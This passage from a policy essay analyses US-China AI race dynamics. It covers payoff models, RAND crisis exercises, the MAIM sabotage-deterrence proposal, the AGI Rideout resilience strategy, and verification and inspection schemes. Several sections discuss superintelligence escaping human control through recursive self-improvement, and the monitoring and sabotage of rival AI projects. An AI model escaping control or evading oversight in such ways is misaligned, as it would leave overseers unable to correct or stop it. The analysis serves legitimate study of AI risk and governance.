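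The plan needs a lead that is large, lasting and known to the leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules for a temporary lead makes no sense. A leader that does not know the size of its lead also cannot tell how long it can safely pause. Every government is also inclined to think that its own programme is more careful than its rivals'.

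Rendall and colleagues also doubt the plan's political assumptions. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while it is losing the race, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated with consequences that Washington is willing to accept. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Officials might instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they think defeat would be worse, a danger that *Superintelligence Strategy* warned about in 2025.

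These replies do not help a state whose rival is certain to race. In the worked game, such a state gets −0.4 from racing and −1.2 from restraint, and nothing in *The Manhattan Trap* implies otherwise. The case for racing is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the rival has already started, and there is little such evidence so far.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, separately argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable by bringing clarity sooner. The effect depends on what the powers learn. Proof that superintelligence is dangerous would favour restraint. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that certainty that it is possible encourages racing, because the leader grows confident and the side that is behind grows desperate. Moderate doubt makes a pause more attractive, since neither side knows whether there is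 anything to win.

### Officials at the table

RAND has also tested how people reason about such a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants, guided by someone playing the National Security Advisor, advised the American president on a crisis. In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support.

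Participants often wanted to help American companies with capital investment and looser energy rules, and some considered giving them secret government data. Their other advice depended on their existing beliefs. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a great advantage favoured more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

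The participants also had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a company had AGI and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. This uncertainty matters for the theory because most of the models assume that both sides know the size of the prize.

Six discussions cannot show how often real officials would choose to race, and the participants did not have to face the consequences of their choices. The scenario also began with a Chinese crash programme already approved, so it could not test whether China would start one, or whether an earlier American decision might have provoked it. Predd and colleagues do provide a plausible account of how belief in a decisive advantage leads sensible people to recommend dangerous policies.

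### Countries are not single players

All the two-country models treat a state as a single actor with one set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limits, since they assume that governments direct the work and can always shift resources from safety to speed. But private companies build the leading American AI models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how sharply a company and its government can disagree.

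Trust is harder when there are more players. If a state faces one rival with an 80% chance of restraint, that chance is well above the 44% threshold. If it faces four independent developers, each with the same 80% chance, the chance that all four hold back is 0.8^4, or about 41%, which is below the threshold. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms in this position. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But if the firms cannot easily see who has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for the others to give up.

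The June directive to Anthropic suggests that a state that agreed to restraint could enforce the agreement on companies it regulates, at least for models it knew about. Enforcement would be harder for models that companies keep to themselves.

The more serious difficulty is that the people who decide may not share the country's interests. Katzke and Futerman treat the concentration of power at home as one of the harms of winning, but the leaders who would hold that power could see it as a benefit. If racing alone is worth 6 rather than 4 to a president or chief executive, that person's expected payoff from it is 6 − 12*p*, and restraint is the better response to a rival's restraint only when the risk of disaster exceeds 25%. At 20%, such a leader would race even against a rival that was certain to restrain. The warning about tyranny is therefore hard to reconcile with the model of the rational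 state, and it may be the more realistic of the two.

Divided countries are also worse at keeping secrets. Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowers as one way to verify compliance with a treaty, and an engineer who fears a coup has a strong reason to speak out. In the earlier example, a one-in-six chance of exposure was enough to restore a rival's trust. But speaking out would probably be riskier for an engineer in China than for one in the United States, so a lack of whistleblowers would be weaker evidence of compliance in China.

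## Two proposals for stability: deterrence by sabotage, and resilience to a rival's lead

In the race game, a state holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Two American proposals try to keep the peace with less trust. In one, each side threatens to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. The other prepares a country to withstand a rival's lead, so that its leaders have less reason to attack.

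### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The sabotage proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose authors include Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They argue that one state's superintelligence would threaten every other state, whether it obeyed its owner or escaped control. Rivals would disable the project before it was finished, so a government that expected this would have little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty.

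Sabotage would begin with spying on the developers. A rival could then covertly disrupt a model's training, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, bomb them or, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep this from escalating out of control, governments would explain in advance what they would do at each stage and build large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

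MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens action before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy.

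### Seeing the project and recognising the line

MAIM can work only if rivals can see each other's progress, know what progress is unacceptable and have the means to disrupt it. The largest data centres are easy to find because they cost billions of dollars and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax.

Activity inside a data centre is harder to judge. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival may be unable to tell how dangerous a model is even if its developers work in the open. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

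Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose one in ten of a rival's large projects is dangerous, and a spy service recognises 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Out of 100 projects, it would flag 8 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones, so about 69% of its alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whatever doctrine governments adopt. That is true, but more of the errors would lead to attacks under a doctrine of acting on such alarms.

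The line is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The paper gives the example of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and according to the paper, people would probably lose control.

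Wildeford and Delaney object that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, also says that progress at that pace would probably give China time to notice and respond.

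Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a grid failure is obvious to everyone, while outsiders cannot see when a laboratory's staff stop directing the AI agents that already do much of its programming. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short.

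Secret government projects make it harder for rivals to see progress and to recognise when it has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. An isolated military network is much harder to break into than a company's chat system. Outsiders also cannot tell what a military computer is working on, so a weapons laboratory could be well short of recursive AI self-improvement and be unable to prove it without exposing its secrets.

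*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which Chinese satellites would detect. But a weapons laboratory can run a model that a company has already trained without building a conspicuous new compound.

### Whether sabotage would stop it

The case for sabotage is strongest when a rival trains its AI at a few huge sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and notes that rivals could sabotage it during construction. Mazarr doubts that either country could disable the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. Both claims may be right, since stopping one project is easier than disabling a whole industry.

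A government might also be afraid to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected them to think that way, it would ignore their threats.

In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a state threatened with sabotage gains little by giving in, because stopping its project would lose it roughly as much as sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still be useful. It might push a determined state towards less dangerous research methods or force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the state fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would have ample evidence of its hostile intentions.

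This is a more modest claim than saying that nobody would dare to begin. The inference about intentions is also doubtful, because a government has good reasons to protect expensive data centres from criminals, terrorists and surprise attack.

### Keeping dangerous AI from small groups

MAIM would do little to deter terrorist groups with no data centres, so *Superintelligence Strategy* adds a policy of nonproliferation, modelled on controls over uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments would control access to advanced chips, the weights of the most dangerous models, and dangerous answers from models sold to the public.

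Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and cameras that reveal tampering would help them. Chips could measure their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and lock themselves if someone moved them to a forbidden country. The main task for model weights is preventing theft. AI companies would also screen requests for signs of misuse, as DNA companies screen orders.

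The paper concentrates on chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. It also reports a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and the model's test results. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls help much less once a dangerous model's weights are public, when even a small group could use it.

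The paper proposes such controls only for dual-use capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and give attackers an advantage over defenders. For example, according to the paper, attackers would probably have a lasting advantage against power and water systems, which often go years without updates, but not against a frequently updated web browser.

Rival governments could support these measures, as they could DNA screening. But better protection against thieves would also keep out foreign spies, and MAIM relies partly on rivals being able to spy on AI companies. Governments would then need inspections to get information they could no longer get by spying.

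### Riding out a rival's lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, advises the United States to become less vulnerable by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the weapons that rivals design with AI. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader.

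Mueller had already described many of the protective measures in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A country can defend its data centres directly, hide or strengthen them, keep spare capacity in allied countries and avoid depending on any single site.

The difference between the proposals is easiest to see in a simple calculation. Suppose that a government sees a probability *b* that its rival is about to gain a dangerous lead, and that sabotage would prevent this with probability *w*. The lead would cost the government's own country *L*, and the attack, including the risk of war, would cost *C*. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if

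*b* × *w* × *L* > *C*

If *b* is 0.5, *w* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, sabotage has an expected benefit of 30, which exceeds *C*, so it looks worthwhile. If the country has prepared well enough to halve *L*, the benefit falls to 15, which is less than *C*, and the country does better to wait. The rival can also reduce the benefit to 15 by protecting its data centres well enough to lower *w* to 0.3.

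MAIM depends on sabotage remaining attractive, because a threat deters nobody if carrying it out would hurt the country making it more than it helped, whereas Rideout is meant to make sabotage unattractive. A government could combine parts of the two, but each success in protecting data centres would weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

The proposals also differ on how a rival would interpret the protection of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think that hardening them could look like a drastic escalation. Mueller replies in effect that most such protection adds little offensive power and so should not make a rival much less secure. The answer depends on what a lead in AI brings. The protection resembles Jervis's line of forts if the lead brings only ordinary advantages, but it is more like a missile shield if the lead brings a decisive weapon, because it keeps the project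 safe until the weapon is ready.

### The price of resilience

Mueller acknowledges that a country pays for most of its protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Duplicate facilities and stricter security also slow the AI work they protect. An attacker can target the weakest point, so partial protection may achieve little. Private companies may resist paying for protection.

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous online review of the Rideout paper, finds little support for the paper's description of the strategy as "relatively low-cost". According to the review, the plan includes two new government bodies, one to develop countermeasures and one to monitor foreign AI. An anonymous review is weak evidence, but Mueller's own list of costs supports this criticism.

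Resilience may help a country make up for a late start. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents and misuse will reduce the benefits of AI, so a country that manages those risks well could overtake one that got advanced AI first. Suppose that AI brings each country a benefit of 10 a year. The leader loses 4 of this to accidents, while a more careful country starts two years later but loses only 2. The leader then gains 6 a year and the careful country gains 8. Eight years after the leader started, each has gained 48, and from then on the careful country is ahead.

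That comparison and Rideout both assume that the leader does not use its two-year head start to defeat the other country. The review's most serious objection is that a self-improving AI could increase its owner's lead faster than anyone could adapt, in which case riding out the transition would only postpone defeat.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Like Fearon, he expects its ideas to take time to produce real advantages. If that forecast is wrong, a country that spent its money on backup power instead of protecting its nuclear deterrent will have prepared for the wrong danger.

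Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is close to Rideout but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. It also calls for better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr concedes that the promises would achieve little alone, because the two countries trust each other too little.

### A secret model that designs weapons

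Suppose a spy tells a government that its rival is using a secret model on classified computers to design new weapons, but the spy does not know what kind. The table applies each proposal to this case.

| | MAIM | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Spy more closely and demand an explanation or inspection | Work out which of its own forces are vulnerable and begin countermeasures |
| If the rival refuses to explain | Threaten sabotage, then begin with covert measures | Disperse and protect forces, power supplies and data centres |
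| Most important missing fact | Whether the model is also developing its own successor | What the weapons are and when they could be ready |
| Result of a false alarm | Possibly a war over ordinary weapons research | Spending on defences, some of which may be useful anyway |

MAIM fits this case poorly. Its red line concerns AI that does AI research, and a model can design missiles without crossing it. The rival has also finished training the model, so sabotaging a training run would come too late. Destroying one computer would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. If the computer belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, the rival might mistake the sabotage for the start of an attack on its deterrent.

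Stealing the rival's model might work better. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. The thief would get the same design tool, but not the rival's test data or existing weapon designs.

Under Rideout, the government can start useful work immediately, but it cannot build a specific countermeasure to an unknown weapon. According to the anonymous review, the Rideout paper contradicts itself because it casts doubt on whether spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet relies on them to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time.

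The two tasks differ in difficulty because most new weapons need tests and factories that a rival can watch. Watching them may still provide too little warning if the countermeasure takes years to build, and there might be no warning of a cyber weapon.

When the government has so little information, Rideout is the better guide because many of its early steps would make sense even if the spy were wrong. The case for sabotage would be stronger if the government had good evidence of a recursion and the rival had refused an inspection. Neither proposal gives the government a way to judge whether the rival's lead will last, which participants in Predd and colleagues' crisis exercise especially wanted to know.

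### What inspectors and allies could check

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code and commands in a data centre and report only whether it was creating a forbidden model, so the rival's software and classified work could stay secret. The paper calls this speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspector. Weapons laboratories would probably be the last facilities to admit one. Even if the inspector found no forbidden model, its report would not reveal what new weapons the laboratory was developing.

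Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspectors could check limits on AI itself without exposing a country's secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware or giving them verifiable watermarks. Inspectors would check these markings. This could help with drones and other equipment in the field, but a state hiding a weapons-design model would have little reason to mark it, and an ordinary commercial model can do the design work.

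Allies can also study the dangers together without inspecting a rival. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which Schmidt also co-wrote, proposes a coalition for defensive research, led by the United States and close partners. The coalition would test what the worst governments and groups could do with the most advanced models, including models unlike any that Western companies sell. It would also test whether people might lose control of a highly capable model. Its findings would guide work on countermeasures, with help from AI companies and, where necessary, classified data.

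This research would supply much of what Rideout lacks, because a government that has seen what a model can design knows better what to defend against. It would also give allies a part in the work, which the June cut-off denied them. But it would show only what is possible, so the coalition would still have to rely on intelligence to learn what a rival had actually done. China could see the research as a joint weapons programme, as it might see the similar search for threats that Generous and colleagues recommend for the American laboratories. Publishing the defensive results that are safe to share would reduce that suspicion somewhat.

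Talks between the rivals could deal with the recursion directly. In its 2026 recommendations, IFP, a Washington think tank, urges the American government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical tools for this. These checks would cover much the same activity that MAIM would stop by sabotage, and governments could start developing them before agreeing on any limit.

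Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The checks could establish whether people can stop a system and whether its developer has reported its failures. The governments that negotiate the compact will have to decide whether the checks apply to their own classified models. If they exempt those models, a signatory could continue a secret weapons-design programme.
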